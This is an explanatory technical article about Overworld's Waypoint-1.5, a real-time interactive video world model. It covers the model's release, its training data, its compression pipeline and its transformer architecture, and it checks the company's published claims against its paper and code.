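# Waypoint-1.5: Overworld's real-time world model for consumer PCs

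## What Overworld released in April 2026

Waypoint-1.5 is an interactive video world model, a neural network that generates a moving scene frame by frame while a player steers through it with keyboard and mouse. Overworld, a startup in Providence, Rhode Island, released it on 9 April 2026. It runs locally on a gaming PC, at an advertised maximum of 720p and 60 frames per second. It looks much like a first-person video game. A player starts from a picture of, for example, a frozen valley or a shipwreck, and holds down the W key to walk into it while the network generates the ground ahead.

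The term "world model" covers systems that have little in common. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded the startup World Labs, sorted them into three groups in an essay described in an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). Renderers produce convincing pictures, simulators reproduce a place's physical structure accurately enough to train robots in, and planners predict what a robot or software agent should do next. Waypoint-1.5 is closest to a renderer, but the fit is loose because Overworld optimises "for interaction above anything else", as co-founder Louis Castricato told the AP. It is certainly not a simulator in Li's sense, since Overworld disclaims any guarantee of physical accuracy on the model's download page, *Waypoint-1.5-1B*.

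### The parts of the release

Anyone can download the release's two models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both are versions of one network with about 1.28 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and they differ in the resolution of the images they produce. The 720p version is for desktop graphics cards from NVIDIA's RTX 30 series onward. Overworld made the 360p version by training the network further at the lower resolution, and Overworld's *Waypoint-1.5-1B-360P* recommends this version for gaming laptops.

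The 720p and 360p labels overstate the models' resolution. The larger model works at 1024 by 512 pixels, where 720p normally means 1280 by 720, according to *Waypoint-1.5*, the company's undated technical paper by Rajpal, Matiana and colleagues. The smaller model works at 512 by 256, where 360p normally means 640 by 360. Both produce 57 per cent of the pixels that their labels suggest.

Players need software to run the downloaded model. World Engine, Overworld's inference library, loads the trained model and computes the frames, while a separate program built around it reads the keyboard and draws on the screen. Developers can write their own such program, and Overworld offers Biome, a desktop application that "installs just like a video game", according to the company's *Biome* page. People without a suitable graphics card can use Overworld.stream, a website that runs the model in the cloud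 and shows the video in a browser. Overworld's *Waypoint-1.5* (2026), a post on Hugging Face, also reports nearly a dozen clients and libraries from other developers that use World Engine.

Mac support was not ready at release. Overworld (2026) advertised it in its press release, but according to the Hugging Face post of the same day, it was only coming "soon". Shahbuland Matiana, the other founder, called the release a developer preview in an interview for GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system*.

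### Flat video, with no 3D world behind it

Waypoint-1.5 produces ordinary flat video and contains no 3D objects. Its output is easy to mistake for a 3D world because the scenes have depth and perspective, and the view turns when the player moves the mouse. The technology publication The Decoder, for example, headlined its article *Overworld's Waypoint-1.5 brings AI-generated 3D worlds to Mac and Windows*.

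A conventional video game runs on a game engine, which keeps a record of every wall, tree and character and its position, applies rules for movement and collision, and draws the scene from the player's position. If the player turns away from a tree and back again, the engine redraws the tree because it is still in the record. Waypoint-1.5 instead uses a neural network to predict new frames from the previous frames and the player's controls, without keeping such a record. "There is no game engine," Matiana told GamesBeat, describing a version that the company had tuned on a single game.

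In World Engine's published code, the program keeps stored results from past frames, a frame counter, the latest controls and, for models that accept one, a text prompt between frames. It keeps no list of objects, no coordinates for the player and no map. Developers can follow Overworld's *Quickstart* guide to insert any picture at any point in the sequence, and later frames take it into account. A reset command clears the visual history, which is the program's only record of the place.

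Rajpal and colleagues distinguish their work from text-to-3D generators, which turn a description into a solid model that a game engine can load, and from Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs positioned in space. A designer can save the result of either, relight it or place a character in it, whereas Waypoint-1.5 leaves only a video recording.

The founders see an advantage here, and their favourite example is a door. In a conventional game, a door opens only if a developer has built something behind it. In a Waypoint world, Matiana said, "You can open any door, go into any new area." The network has no room stored behind the door, but it can generate a plausible interior as the player walks through. The room may not be the same on a second visit, once the frames from the first have dropped out of the stored history. Castricato told the AP that no other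 world model lets a player walk through doors. That claim rests on the founder's word, because Rajpal and colleagues measured how fast the model generates frames but reported no test of doors or any other interaction.

### One second of play

Waypoint-1.5 is a diffusion model, which means it generates images by removing noise. In training, engineers add random noise to real video frames and adjust the network until it can estimate how to remove that noise. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new frame over several passes.

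Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora work on the same principle, but they produce clips from a text description to watch later. A playable system can't prepare a clip in advance because it doesn't have the player's future key presses. It has to finish one frame, show it, and use it to generate the next. A continuous stretch of video made this way is called a rollout.

To do this quickly enough on a home computer, the main network works only with compressed video. An autoencoder, which is a pair of small networks, compresses video into latent frames and expands them back into rendered frames, the ordinary pictures that the player sees. Each latent frame represents four consecutive rendered frames, so 15 latent frames make one second of video at 60 frames per second.

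The main network is a transformer. It divides latent frames into patches, called tokens, and works out how much each token should influence the others. Chatbots use the same general design, with words or pieces of words as tokens. The 360p model can run on weaker machines because it processes only 128 tokens per latent frame, compared with 512 for the 720p model.

Suppose a player loads a picture of a forest path, known as the seed frame. The autoencoder compresses the picture, and the transformer processes it once and stores intermediate results so that the first new frame has something to continue from. When the player then holds down W and pushes the mouse to the left, Biome bundles the code numbers of the pressed keys (87 for W in Overworld's sample program), the speed and direction of the mouse, and the movement of the scroll wheel. World Engine fills a blank latent frame with random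 noise.

The transformer now processes this noisy frame four times. On each pass, it combines the frame's tokens with the control bundle and the stored results from earlier frames, then outputs a correction that the library applies. The frame is still mostly noise after the first pass and is clean after the fourth. In Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.world_engine*, a fifth pass over the finished frame stores results for later frames without changing the picture. The autoencoder then expands the latent frame into four pictures, in which the path is a little closer and the view has begun to turn left, and Biome displays them in order.

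All of this has to finish within a fifteenth of a second, about 67 milliseconds, to keep the video at 60 frames per second. The cycle then starts again with new noise and a new reading of the controls. Each second, the transformer makes 75 passes and the autoencoder produces 60 frames. The player's input can affect the video only 15 times a second, because the four frames in each group share one set of control inputs.

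### The company and its case for local running

Castricato and Matiana started Overworld, formerly Wayfarer Labs, in 2025. Castricato, the chief executive, left a doctorate at Brown University for it because he had concluded that fundamental research on language models was over and only applications remained. Matiana, who heads mathematical research, traced the idea to the lucid dreams of his teens, in which he knew he was dreaming and could fight dragons at will. He told GamesBeat that the appearance of Sora in 2024 convinced them it was time to build something like it. The company is small, and its technical paper lists 15 names. In January 2026 Overworld (2026) announced a first funding round of $4.5 million, led by the venture firm Kindred Ventures. In April GamesBeat reported that the company had raised about $5 million in total and was looking for more.

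Overworld, which calls itself "The Local World Modeling Company", bases its argument for running models at home on what it calls the "immersion gap". *Waypoint-1.5 Brings Real-Time AI Worlds to Everyday GPUs* (2026), the announcement on its website, defines this as the difference between watching a scene and feeling inside it. Overworld argues that closing the gap takes more than sharper pictures, because the scene must also react at once and stay consistent as the player explores it. A model on a distant server is at a disadvantage because every key press has to travel to the data centre and every frame has to travel back, with delays that vary. Cost is also part of the argument. Matiana said in the press release that systems which run only on clusters of machines "remain demos".

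In the Hacker News post *Waypoint 1.1, a local-first world model for interactive simulation*, Castricato, writing as lcastricato, predicted that world models would advance fastest if people could run them on their own machines and modify them, as they already do with language models.

Running the model locally removes the network delay, but the graphics card still needs time for its 75 passes a second, and most home cards are slower than what a data centre can offer. The promise of wide access is harder to reconcile with the product. In January the company said that anyone would be able to access and run its model, even on a Chromebook, a cheap laptop that does most of its work in a browser. Biome's page lists an NVIDIA card with at least 16 GB of memory as a requirement and directs everyone else to Overworld.stream, which runs the model in a data centre.

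### Waypoint-1, the January predecessor

That January announcement was for Waypoint-1, which Overworld released as a research preview, warning that it fell short of the visual quality, stability and depth the company wanted. The model had 2.3 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Waypoint-1.5, and produced video at 360p. Overworld had trained it on 10,000 hours of game video. Players could guide it with typed descriptions as well as with the controls. Waypoint-1.5's network takes in only past frames and control inputs. Rajpal and colleagues describe a separate layer that first turns a typed request into a starting picture, a short video and matching controls for the network.

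Overworld's *Waypoint-1-Small*, the model's download page, distinguishes continuations from generations. In a continuation, the network extends what the seed frame already shows, such as a fire that keeps flickering while the player stands still. A generation begins when the player turns around or walks a long way, so that the network has to produce things that no earlier frame contained. Overworld expected plausible continuations of any picture. It listed possible failures for generations, including trouble with faces, people, animals and readable text, and controls that had no effect in some situations.

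Waypoint-1 also had a context window, the span of past frames the model can use, of just two seconds. In the Hacker News thread *Waypoint-1*, started by avaer, the user roskelld described starting from a mock-up of a fantasy game with a weapon in view. As roskelld walked forward, the weapon merged into the scenery and the world blurred into an abstract science-fiction space. Spinning the camera changed the style of everything. This is a single account, but one would expect this result because when a player takes more than two seconds to turn round, the model has no frames of the original view left. Overworld's *Waypoint-1.1-Small* describes an interim version that had further training but the same size and the same list of failures.

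In April, Overworld named two shortcomings, visual fidelity and accessibility. It did not mention forgetting, although the new model's context window grew to an advertised ten seconds. To improve accessibility, the company offered the 360p version and a network little more than half the size. It credited much of the improvement in the worlds' appearance and stability to far more training footage, which Rajpal and colleagues put at more than 100,000 hours of recorded play.

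## The training data: game recordings, control inputs and video compression

Overworld trained Waypoint-1.5 on recordings of video game sessions, each with a log of the player's key presses and mouse movements. It calls this dataset Owl-Control. A network trained on the video alone could reproduce the look of a walk through a forest, but it would have no way to learn that the W key controls the movement.

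Ordinary video generators don't need a record of control inputs, so they can learn from almost any footage. The Chinese company Tencent gathered more than 10 million hours of raw video for its HunyuanVideo 1.5 generator and cut it into clips of two to ten seconds, according to Tencent's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025). Overworld's 100,000 hours are about a hundredth of that. Footage with a matching input log is much scarcer, since people who post gameplay videos online rarely publish their key presses too.

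Waypoint-1.5 has to produce the next scene from the current scene and the player's action. Rajpal and colleagues describe the purpose of the pairing backwards, as learning a mapping "from game state to player action", which is what a program that plays games needs.

### What the recordings contain

The footage comes from hundreds of games of various genres and visual styles, at 720p and 60 frames per second. The log records whether each key is pressed, how the mouse moves and how the scroll wheel turns, with up to 10,000 readings a second for each. An ordinary gaming mouse reports its movement about 1,000 times a second, so most readings at the full rate would contain nothing new. Rajpal and colleagues refer to "controller inputs" throughout, but they list no gamepad, and the released models accept only keyboard and mouse input.

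The log records which keys a player pressed, but not what those keys do in each game. W walks forward in most PC games, but E might open a door in one and lean round a corner in another. Mouse movement is also ambiguous because players choose their own sensitivity, so the same hand movement can turn the view by 20 degrees for one player and 90 for another. Rajpal and colleagues do not describe any step that standardizes inputs across games or players. The network presumably has to infer from the preceding frames how a given game responds, or else predict an average response.

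They also publish no list of games and no hours per game. An even split among 500 games would give each one 200 hours, but a few popular titles could easily make up a large share. In a Hacker News thread about Waypoint-1, the user roskelld reported that a fantasy scene ended up with an interface much like that of the science-fiction game *Cyberpunk 2077*, including a pop-up box, and guessed that the game had featured heavily in the training data. This is one session with the older model, so it is weak evidence of the mix of games in Owl-Control, but it is consistent with footage that includes menus and on-screen indicators as well as scenery.

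### Who made them

Rajpal and colleagues say that a "high-fidelity hardware logging layer" produced the logs. They name no players, contractor or game studio, and do not say whether the players were staff, paid recruits or volunteers. Overworld's guide to World Engine also uses the name Owl-Control, as the source of the code numbers for the keys, which suggests that the name covers a recording program or format as well as the footage.

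Most of the 100,000 hours of footage probably came from people outside Overworld. Playing that much would take 50 people a year of full-time work. Overworld began in 2025 and its paper lists 15 authors, so its own staff can hardly have done it all.

The input logs are also evidence that the training footage didn't come from streaming sites, where video is easy to get but comes without key presses. A company can infer the missing key presses from the video with a network called an inverse dynamics model. Overworld has one and uses it to prepare starting material from typed requests, but Rajpal and colleagues describe training inputs that the logging layer recorded during play. Recorded inputs are better because an inverse dynamics model makes mistakes, and the world model would learn those mistakes.

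### Ten times the data, or a hundred

In its release post, Overworld attributes Waypoint-1.5's improvement to "nearly 100x more data" than Waypoint-1. The company repeats the figure on the download pages for the 720p and 360p models, and GamesBeat reported it as "roughly 100 times". But the published hours of training data rose only about tenfold, from 10,000 for Waypoint-1 to just over 100,000 for Waypoint-1.5. Overworld doesn't explain the discrepancy in any of these sources.

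A higher frame rate would put more frames into each hour, but Waypoint-1's footage seems to have run at 60 frames per second already. When a user in avaer's thread said 10,000 hours seemed low for a world model, Castricato replied that "60fps training data goes a long way".

Resolution could account for part of the gap. A 720p picture has four times as many pixels as a 360p one, so if Overworld trained Waypoint-1 on 360p footage and measured data in pixels instead of hours, ten times the hours would make 40 times the data. Reaching 100 times the data would still take about 250,000 hours, and "over 100,000" would be an unusual way to describe that total.

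Overworld may instead have counted all the footage that the network processed during training, including repeated passes over the same recordings. Or it may have used only a tenth of the 10,000 hours for the Waypoint-1 model it had in mind. Both explanations are guesses, and unless Overworld publishes its method of counting, the available figures support only a factor of ten.

### Fifteen buckets a second

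The transformer takes one set of control inputs per latent frame, or 15 a second, and the logs contain far more than that. After screening the footage for unsafe material, Overworld divides each second of the log into 15 slots, or buckets, and reduces each bucket to one snapshot. It treats the three inputs differently:

- **Keys:** the snapshot marks which keys are down, in a row of 256 positions that apparently correspond to the keys' code numbers. (Rajpal and colleagues call these positions buckets as well.)
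- **Mouse:** Overworld adds up all the movement since the previous snapshot, horizontally and vertically, and keeps the two totals.
- **Scroll wheel:** the snapshot keeps only the direction.

For example, one 67-millisecond bucket might come from a recording of a player walking along a forest path. In this time the game shows four pictures and the logger takes up to 667 readings. The player holds W throughout, moves the mouse 30 units left and then 6 units right, and scrolls the wheel down two notches. In the snapshot for this bucket, position 87, the code for W, is on and every other key is off. The mouse entry is the net movement, 24 units left and none up or down, and the scroll entry is "down". The autoencoder compresses the four pictures into one latent frame, which Overworld stores as a pair with the snapshot.

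The snapshot omits the 6-unit correction, the second notch of the wheel and the order of events. This hardly matters for walking and looking around, but it matters more when the player shakes the mouse quickly. If the mouse moves 20 units left and 20 units right within one bucket, the total is zero, and the network has to learn from pictures in which the view jerks about while the mouse appears to be still.

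Short key taps may also be a problem. Rajpal and colleagues don't say what happens when a player presses and releases a key within one bucket. If the snapshot records the state of the keys at a single instant, it can miss the tap. This should be rare, because most key presses last longer than 67 milliseconds and would appear in at least one snapshot.

During play, the program passes World Engine the same kind of information. Overworld's guide calls the mouse entry a velocity, while Rajpal and colleagues call it a displacement. The two differ only by a constant factor when the buckets have a fixed length, so a developer writing a new program for World Engine mainly has to get the scale right.

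### A borrowed autoencoder

Overworld makes the latent frames with TAEHV 1.5, a free autoencoder by the developer Ollin Boer Bohan (madebyollin on GitHub). The name stands for "Tiny AutoEncoder for Hunyuan Video", and version 1.5 imitates the much larger autoencoder in Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5.

Engineers train an autoencoder's two networks, the encoder and the decoder, together. They adjust both to reduce the difference between the original video and the restored one, so the numbers the encoder produces come to hold the information most useful for restoring the video. Video can be compressed a lot because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and so do successive frames.

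Tencent's encoder shrinks the picture 16-fold in both width and height, turns every four frames into one, and describes each remaining position with 32 numbers, called channels. TAEHV 1.5 uses a far smaller network to produce latent frames of the same shape, which they must have to work in the same latent space. Rajpal and colleagues write that its latent frames are much more compact than those of the original autoencoder, but that can't be right if the original is the one in HunyuanVideo 1.5. They may have been thinking of the first HunyuanVideo, or of the size of the network.

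The saving matters because the decoder has to produce 60 frames per second during play. *Tiny AutoEncoder for Hunyuan Video*, by madebyollin, compares a full-size decoder with a tiny one, although for the first HunyuanVideo rather than version 1.5. On a GH200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, the full-size decoder took two to three seconds to decode 61 frames of 512 by 320 pixels, or 20 to 30 frames per second, and needed 6 to 9 GB of memory. The tiny one took about half a second and needed less than half a gigabyte. The frames in this test were less than a third the size of those the 720p Waypoint model makes.

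Rajpal and colleagues report that TAEHV 1.5 decodes about 800 frames per second on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card. At that speed, decoding a group of four frames takes 5 of the 67 milliseconds available when playing at 60 frames per second. They call this negligible, which is fair for play at that rate on this card. But their best result for the transformer on the same card is about 9 milliseconds per latent frame at the larger picture size, so decoding would add more than half to that time unless the two steps overlap. They give no decoding speed for slower cards, where this would matter more.

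TAEHV gains speed by giving up some picture quality. In an early version of the project's page, written before version 1.5, madebyollin warned that the output was usually "blurrier/more-artifacty" than that of the full-size autoencoders, based mostly on looking at samples. *Tiny AutoEncoder for Hunyuan Video*, drawthingsai's copy of the project, has later text that recommends TAEHV for live previews and interactive video but notes that it still doesn't match the full-size versions.

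Rajpal and colleagues describe the loss as "a small amount of reconstruction fidelity" but publish no measurement of it. A simple test would be to run game footage through the encoder and straight back through the decoder, without the world model. Any blur this added would come from the autoencoder alone. It would also show a limit on Waypoint-1.5's picture quality, since the transformer can't make the final picture sharper than the decoder can draw it. Because TAEHV 1.5 approximates Tencent's latent space, someone who saved the latent frames from a session could in principle decode them afterwards with Tencent's full-size decoder and get a better-looking recording, though this wouldn't improve the picture during play.

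### From pixels to tokens

Each pixel has three colour values, for red, green and blue. Four pictures of 1024 by 512 pixels therefore contain about 6.3 million values, which the encoder reduces to 65,536. The transformer handles these values as 512 tokens.

| Stage | 720p model | 360p model |
|---|---|---|
| Four pictures, as colour values | 4 × 1024 × 512 × 3 = 6,291,456 | 4 × 512 × 256 × 3 = 1,572,864 |
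| One latent frame, as numbers | 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 | 32 × 16 × 32 = 16,384 |
| Tokens | 16 × 32 = 512 | 8 × 16 = 128 |

The encoder cuts the number of values by a factor of 96 in both models. Each position in the latent frame uses 32 numbers to describe a 16-by-16-pixel square over four successive pictures, which contains 3,072 colour values. The reduction in bytes is closer to a factor of 48, because a colour value normally takes 8 bits and the autoencoder works with 16-bit numbers. Thirty-two numbers are plenty for a patch of sky but leave little room for the detail in small text or a distant face.

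The last step, from latent frame to tokens, expands the data rather than compressing it. A small learned layer takes each block of two by two positions, 128 numbers in all, and turns it into the 2,048 numbers that the transformer uses for one token. Each token represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels across four pictures. The layer groups positions so that the transformer has fewer tokens to compare. Within a frame, the transformer relates every token to every other, which makes about 262,000 pairs for 512 tokens. One token per latent position would mean 2,048 tokens and 16 times as many pairs. The 360p model has a quarter as many tokens as the 720p model, and therefore a sixteenth as many pairs.

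Overworld runs the encoder over the footage once, before training, and stores the resulting latent frames. At two bytes per number, the latent frames for 100,000 hours at the larger size would take up about 700 terabytes, compared with roughly 34,000 terabytes for the uncompressed frames. Ordinary video files are also far smaller than uncompressed frames, but the training program would have to decode them and run the encoder again each time it reused a clip.

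### What "720p" refers to

The 720p label fits the training recordings, but the model generates smaller frames, so Overworld must shrink the footage at some point. The aspect ratio also changes, from standard widescreen 16:9 to 2:1. Rajpal and colleagues don't say whether they crop the footage or squeeze it.

Overworld's sample program for the larger model resizes the starting picture to 1024 by 512 without cropping it. This reduces the height of a 16:9 picture by 11 per cent relative to its width, so a round shield looks slightly flat. If Overworld resized the training footage the same way, a program that displays the output would need to stretch it back to 16:9.

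The same sample program writes the generated pictures to a video file without enlarging them. Any program that fills a 1280 by 720 window has to enlarge them, but ordinary enlargement only spreads the existing detail over more pixels. Tencent's generator has a second network that sharpens detail and corrects distortions as it raises the video to 1080p. Rajpal and colleagues describe no such network in Waypoint-1.5. According to their figures, the model generates a 1024 by 512 picture, whatever its size on the player's screen.

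### Packing clips into one sequence

The transformer trains on sequences of latent frames with their control snapshots. Rajpal and colleagues report that a clip is 192 latent frames long, which is 768 pictures or 12.8 seconds of play. In the 720p model, a clip contains 98,304 tokens.

Graphics cards work most efficiently on sequences of equal length, and shorter clips leave a gap at the end. Overworld fills the gap with other clips, because processing blank tokens would waste computation. A sequence with room for 192 latent frames might hold 72 from a racing game followed by 120 from a fantasy game. Every token has a number that identifies its clip, and a mask blocks any exchange between tokens with different numbers. The mask prevents the network from using the racing frames to predict the first frames of the fantasy game, which would teach it that race tracks sometimes turn into dungeons.

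Rajpal and colleagues add that packing lets the model train on "long effective context windows". Packing keeps long sequences full, but it doesn't give a short clip more history. The fantasy clip in the example lasts eight seconds, so the network has at most eight seconds of history to use, however long the packed sequence is. Even a full clip lasts only 12.8 seconds, so none shows a player leaving a room and coming back a minute later.

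## The network that predicts the next frame

The transformer that Overworld trains on these clips has 1,281,959,992 parameters, most of them in a stack of 24 blocks. Each patch of the frame in progress enters the stack as a token, a list of 2,048 numbers, and each block changes that list in two main ways. An attention layer adds information from other tokens in the same frame and in earlier ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network, then processes each token on its own and adds the result to it. After the last block, an output layer converts each token into 128 numbers, the correction to that patch of the noisy latent frame.

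### Where the parameters are

Rajpal and colleagues publish the total and the main dimensions but no breakdown. Readers can calculate one from the layer shapes in Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.world_model*, the part of World Engine that builds the network.

An attention layer has four tables of weights, two of 2,048 by 2,048 and two of 2,048 by 1,024, for a total of 12.6 million parameters. The MLP expands each token from 2,048 numbers to 8,192 and then shrinks it back to 2,048, which takes 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 weights, or 33.6 million. Across 24 blocks, these two kinds of layer account for 86 per cent of the network's parameters. Most of the remaining 175 million parameters feed the player's controls and the noise level into the network.

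| Part | Parameters (millions) | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs, 24 × 33.6 | 805.3 | Process each token on its own |
| Attention, 24 × 12.6 | 302.0 | Moves information between tokens |
| Control fusion, 8 × 12.6 | 100.7 | Mixes the controls into the tokens |
| Noise modulation, one shared set | 25.2 | Adjusts the blocks to the noise level |
| Noise embedding | 21.0 | Turns the noise level into 2,048 numbers |
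| Control embedding | 18.9 | Turns keys, mouse and wheel into 2,048 numbers |
| Output normalization | 8.4 | Rescales the tokens before the output layer |
| Patch layers, in and out | 0.5 | Convert latent patches to tokens and back |
| Small items | 0.05 | Mainly a separate noise offset for each block |
| **Total** | **1,282.0** | |

The parts in this tally add up exactly to the published parameter count if the noise embedding has a middle layer of 8,192 numbers and the output layer follows the paper's diagram, which differs slightly from the code. The breakdown is therefore very probably right.

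Rajpal and colleagues write that every block receives the controls, but the parameter count contradicts this. Fusion layers in all 24 blocks would need 302 million parameters, and only 175 million are left for everything outside attention and the MLPs. Eight layers would fit, or one in every third block. Overworld's code has a setting for the interval between fusion layers.

None of these sizes depends on the number of tokens in a frame, so the 360p model can use the same layers, and Overworld lists the same parameter count for both versions. Overworld could therefore make the 360p model by training the higher-resolution model further instead of starting again.

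### Attention within a frame and between frames

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a shorter list of numbers. It compares one token's query with another token's key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products to get a score. The higher the score, the more of the other token's value goes into the result. Token i receives the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over all the tokens j that it may use, where the weights aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ/8) are positive and add up to one.

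Suppose the player on the forest path is turning left, and one patch of the new frame should contain half a tree trunk. The neighbouring patch contains the other half, and the previous frame shows the same trunk a little further left. Attention lets the network combine this information. It runs 32 comparisons, called heads, in parallel. Each head uses queries and keys of 64 numbers, and different heads can detect different relationships.

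Rajpal and colleagues use what they call frame-causal attention. Each token can draw on every token in its own frame and in earlier frames, but not in later ones. A chatbot's attention is stricter, because each word can depend only on the words before it. The patches of a picture have no such order, and the top left corner has to be consistent with the bottom right, so Waypoint-1.5 processes all 512 tokens of a frame together.

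The order of the frames matters because later frames don't exist yet during play, whereas a training clip contains them all. Without a mask to block later frames, the network could learn to predict a frame by copying from the next one, which would be useless in play. Because the mask also prevents later frames from changing a finished one, World Engine can store the finished frame's keys and values in the KV cache instead of computing them again.

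To make that store smaller, the network uses grouped query attention. It has 32 query heads but only 16 key-value heads, so each pair of query heads shares one set of keys and values. This halves the data stored for each past frame and saves 4.2 million parameters per block, about 100 million in all. The drawback is that both heads in a pair must use the same keys, even if separate keys would work better. Rajpal and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary attention, so the effect on picture quality is unknown.

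The paper also lists a "value residual" as part of the network. In Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.attn*, each later block blends its own values with those from the first block, starting with an equal mix that changes during training. Later blocks can then directly use information from the first block that the blocks in between may have diluted.

### The last second in full, the last eight in samples

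Using every past frame would take a lot of computation. At the larger picture size, 128 latent frames contain 65,536 tokens, and every block would have to compare each of the 512 new tokens with all of them. Rajpal and colleagues limit the work with two windows. A local window includes every one of the last 16 latent frames. A wider window, used in every fourth block, spans 128 latent frames but includes only one in eight, so it also contains 16. Each window holds about 8,000 tokens, an eighth of the full number.

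The paper's description of the architecture says that every fourth block uses the wider window in addition to the local one. But in Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.kv_cache*, each block has a single store of past frames, and in every fourth block that store holds the spaced frames instead of the most recent ones. So eighteen blocks use the last second in detail, while the other six use the longer sample plus the frame in progress. In those six, the newest stored frame can be half a second old. The code serves the whole Waypoint family, so it might not match the released model in every detail, but the paper's later section on running the model also describes one store per block.

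At 15 latent frames per second, the spans convert as follows:

| Span | Latent frames | Rendered frames | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local window | 16 | 64 | 1.07 |
| Wider window | 128 | 512 | 8.53 |
| Advertised "10 seconds" | 150 | 600 | 10 |
| Full training clip | 192 | 768 | 12.8 |

Overworld gives the context length as "512 frames" on the model's download page, without specifying whether these are rendered or latent frames. It almost certainly means rendered frames, because the wider window is exactly 512 rendered frames long. A context of 512 latent frames would last 34 seconds, four times as long as the window in the paper. Overworld also advertises a 10-second context on the same page, rounded up from 8.5 seconds.

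In the code, the usable history is slightly shorter still. The 16-frame local window includes the frame being generated, so it covers only 15 earlier frames, or exactly one second. In the wider window, the store replaces its oldest frame every eight steps, so the oldest available frame is between 8 and 8.5 seconds old.

Information can outlast these windows indirectly. The stored keys and values of a frame from eight seconds ago already contain information from earlier frames, which a new frame can then pick up. Through 24 consecutive blocks, information from about a minute ago could in principle reach the new frame. But each step passes on only what the network has already mixed into the tokens, and Rajpal and colleagues don't measure how much is retained. Overworld's prepared clips last at most 12.8 seconds, so a longer memory would be a by-product of training on shorter spans.

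The pattern also suits the graphics card. Overworld uses FlexAttention, a tool in the PyTorch programming library that by default handles tokens in groups of 128. A frame fills exactly four groups in the 720p model and one in the 360p model, so the program can skip a whole frame without checking its tokens one by one.

### Encoding place and time

Attention on its own ignores position. Shuffling the patches of a frame would scramble the picture, but each patch would still get the same scores against the others. The network therefore needs a way to distinguish patches on the left from those on the right, and the latest frames from those several seconds old.

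Waypoint-1.5 uses a version of rotary position embedding, a standard method in language models. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, and each pair as a point on a flat surface. Before the comparison, it rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a token at position p, with rotation speed ω, the pair (a, b) becomes

(a cos ωp − b sin ωp, b cos ωp + a sin ωp).

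When the attention layer compares a query at position p with a key at position r, only the difference between their rotations, ω(p − r), affects the result. An offset such as two patches to the left or three frames back therefore has the same effect anywhere in the picture and at any point in a session.

Overworld's version, OrthoRoPE, uses separate pairs of numbers for horizontal position, vertical position and time. In Overworld's attention code, each spatial direction gets 8 angles and time gets 16. Each angle rotates two numbers, so all 64 numbers in a head carry a position, half of them for time. Rajpal and colleagues describe the 8 and 16 as dimensions instead of angles, which would leave half of the 64 numbers without any position.

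The pairs rotate at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. In a commented version of the code, Hugging Face and Overworld (2025) space the speeds evenly for positions in the picture, while for time each speed differs from the next by a constant factor. Applied to the 720p model's grid of 16 rows and 32 columns, their formula gives vertical rotations between 22.5 and 144 degrees per row. All are below 180 degrees, where a turn in one direction becomes indistinguishable from a turn in the other. For time, the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per latent frame and the slowest takes about 22 minutes to turn full circle. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring frames, and the slower ones help distinguish a frame one second old from one eight seconds old.

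### Adjusting to the noise level

The network processes the same frame at several noise levels. It has to establish the broad layout when the frame is nearly pure noise and correct details when the frame is nearly clean. It uses the same weights for both, so it needs the noise level as an input. Rajpal and colleagues call this level σ, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean frame.

The network first turns σ into 512 numbers by means of waves of different frequencies, and a small MLP converts those into 2,048. Six tables of weights then produce six further lists: a scale s, a bias b and a gate g for the attention layer, and another three for the MLP. Rajpal and colleagues combine them in one formula, known as adaptive layer normalization:

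AdaLN(x) = g · LN(x) · (1 + s) + b.

Here x is a token, and LN brings its numbers to a standard size. The scale and bias then stretch and shift them according to the noise level.

The formula puts the gate in the wrong place, to judge by the paper's own diagram and Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.nn*. In both, the scale and bias act on what goes into a layer, and the gate multiplies what comes out:

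x ← x + g · Layer(LN(x) · (1 + s) + b).

With the gate in this position, setting g to zero switches the layer off completely, whereas in the formula as printed, the bias would still get through. Overworld starts training with all of these lists at zero, so the attention layers and MLPs at first add nothing to the tokens. Their influence grows as training adjusts the gates.

All 24 blocks share the six tables, a design Overworld took from the video generator Wan. Each block adds its own offset of 2,048 numbers before using the tables, so the blocks can still respond differently to the same noise level. Sharing reduces the tables from 604 million parameters to 25 million. Without it, the whole network would have 1.86 billion parameters.

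On the download page, Overworld gives the model's size as 1.2 billion parameters, but Hugging Face's automatic label reads "2B". This may be because the file contains a copy of the shared tables for each block. An automatic count would then come to 1.86 billion, which rounds to two billion.

### From a key press to a moving picture

In the control snapshot from the forest path, W is held down, the mouse is moving 24 units left and the wheel is turning down. The network receives this snapshot as 259 numbers. The first two hold the horizontal and vertical mouse movement. The next 256 represent keys, and all of them are 0 except number 87, the W key, which is 1. The last number holds the direction of the wheel, which Overworld's program for running the model codes as −1, 0 or 1.

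An MLP expands these to 8,192 numbers and then reduces them to 2,048, the same length as a token. The result, c, describes everything the player is doing. Because the keys and the mouse go through this MLP together, the network can learn that walking while turning looks different from walking followed by turning.

In eight of the blocks, between the attention layer and the MLP, a fusion layer mixes c into every token x:

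x ← x + W₃ · SiLU(W₁x + W₂c).

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights that training adjusts. W₁x depends on the patch and W₂c on the controls. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. W₃ turns the result into a change to the token.

The same player input has to affect different parts of the frame differently. When the player walks forward, the ground close by should sweep down and out of view, while a distant mountain should hardly move. If the layer only added W₂c to every token, the key press would change the tokens for both in the same way. SiLU prevents this because it acts on the sum of the two terms. The same control signal can push one patch's numbers above zero, where SiLU lets them through, and leave another's below zero, where SiLU mostly removes them. Later attention layers then spread the effects between patches, which helps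 the parts of the picture move together.

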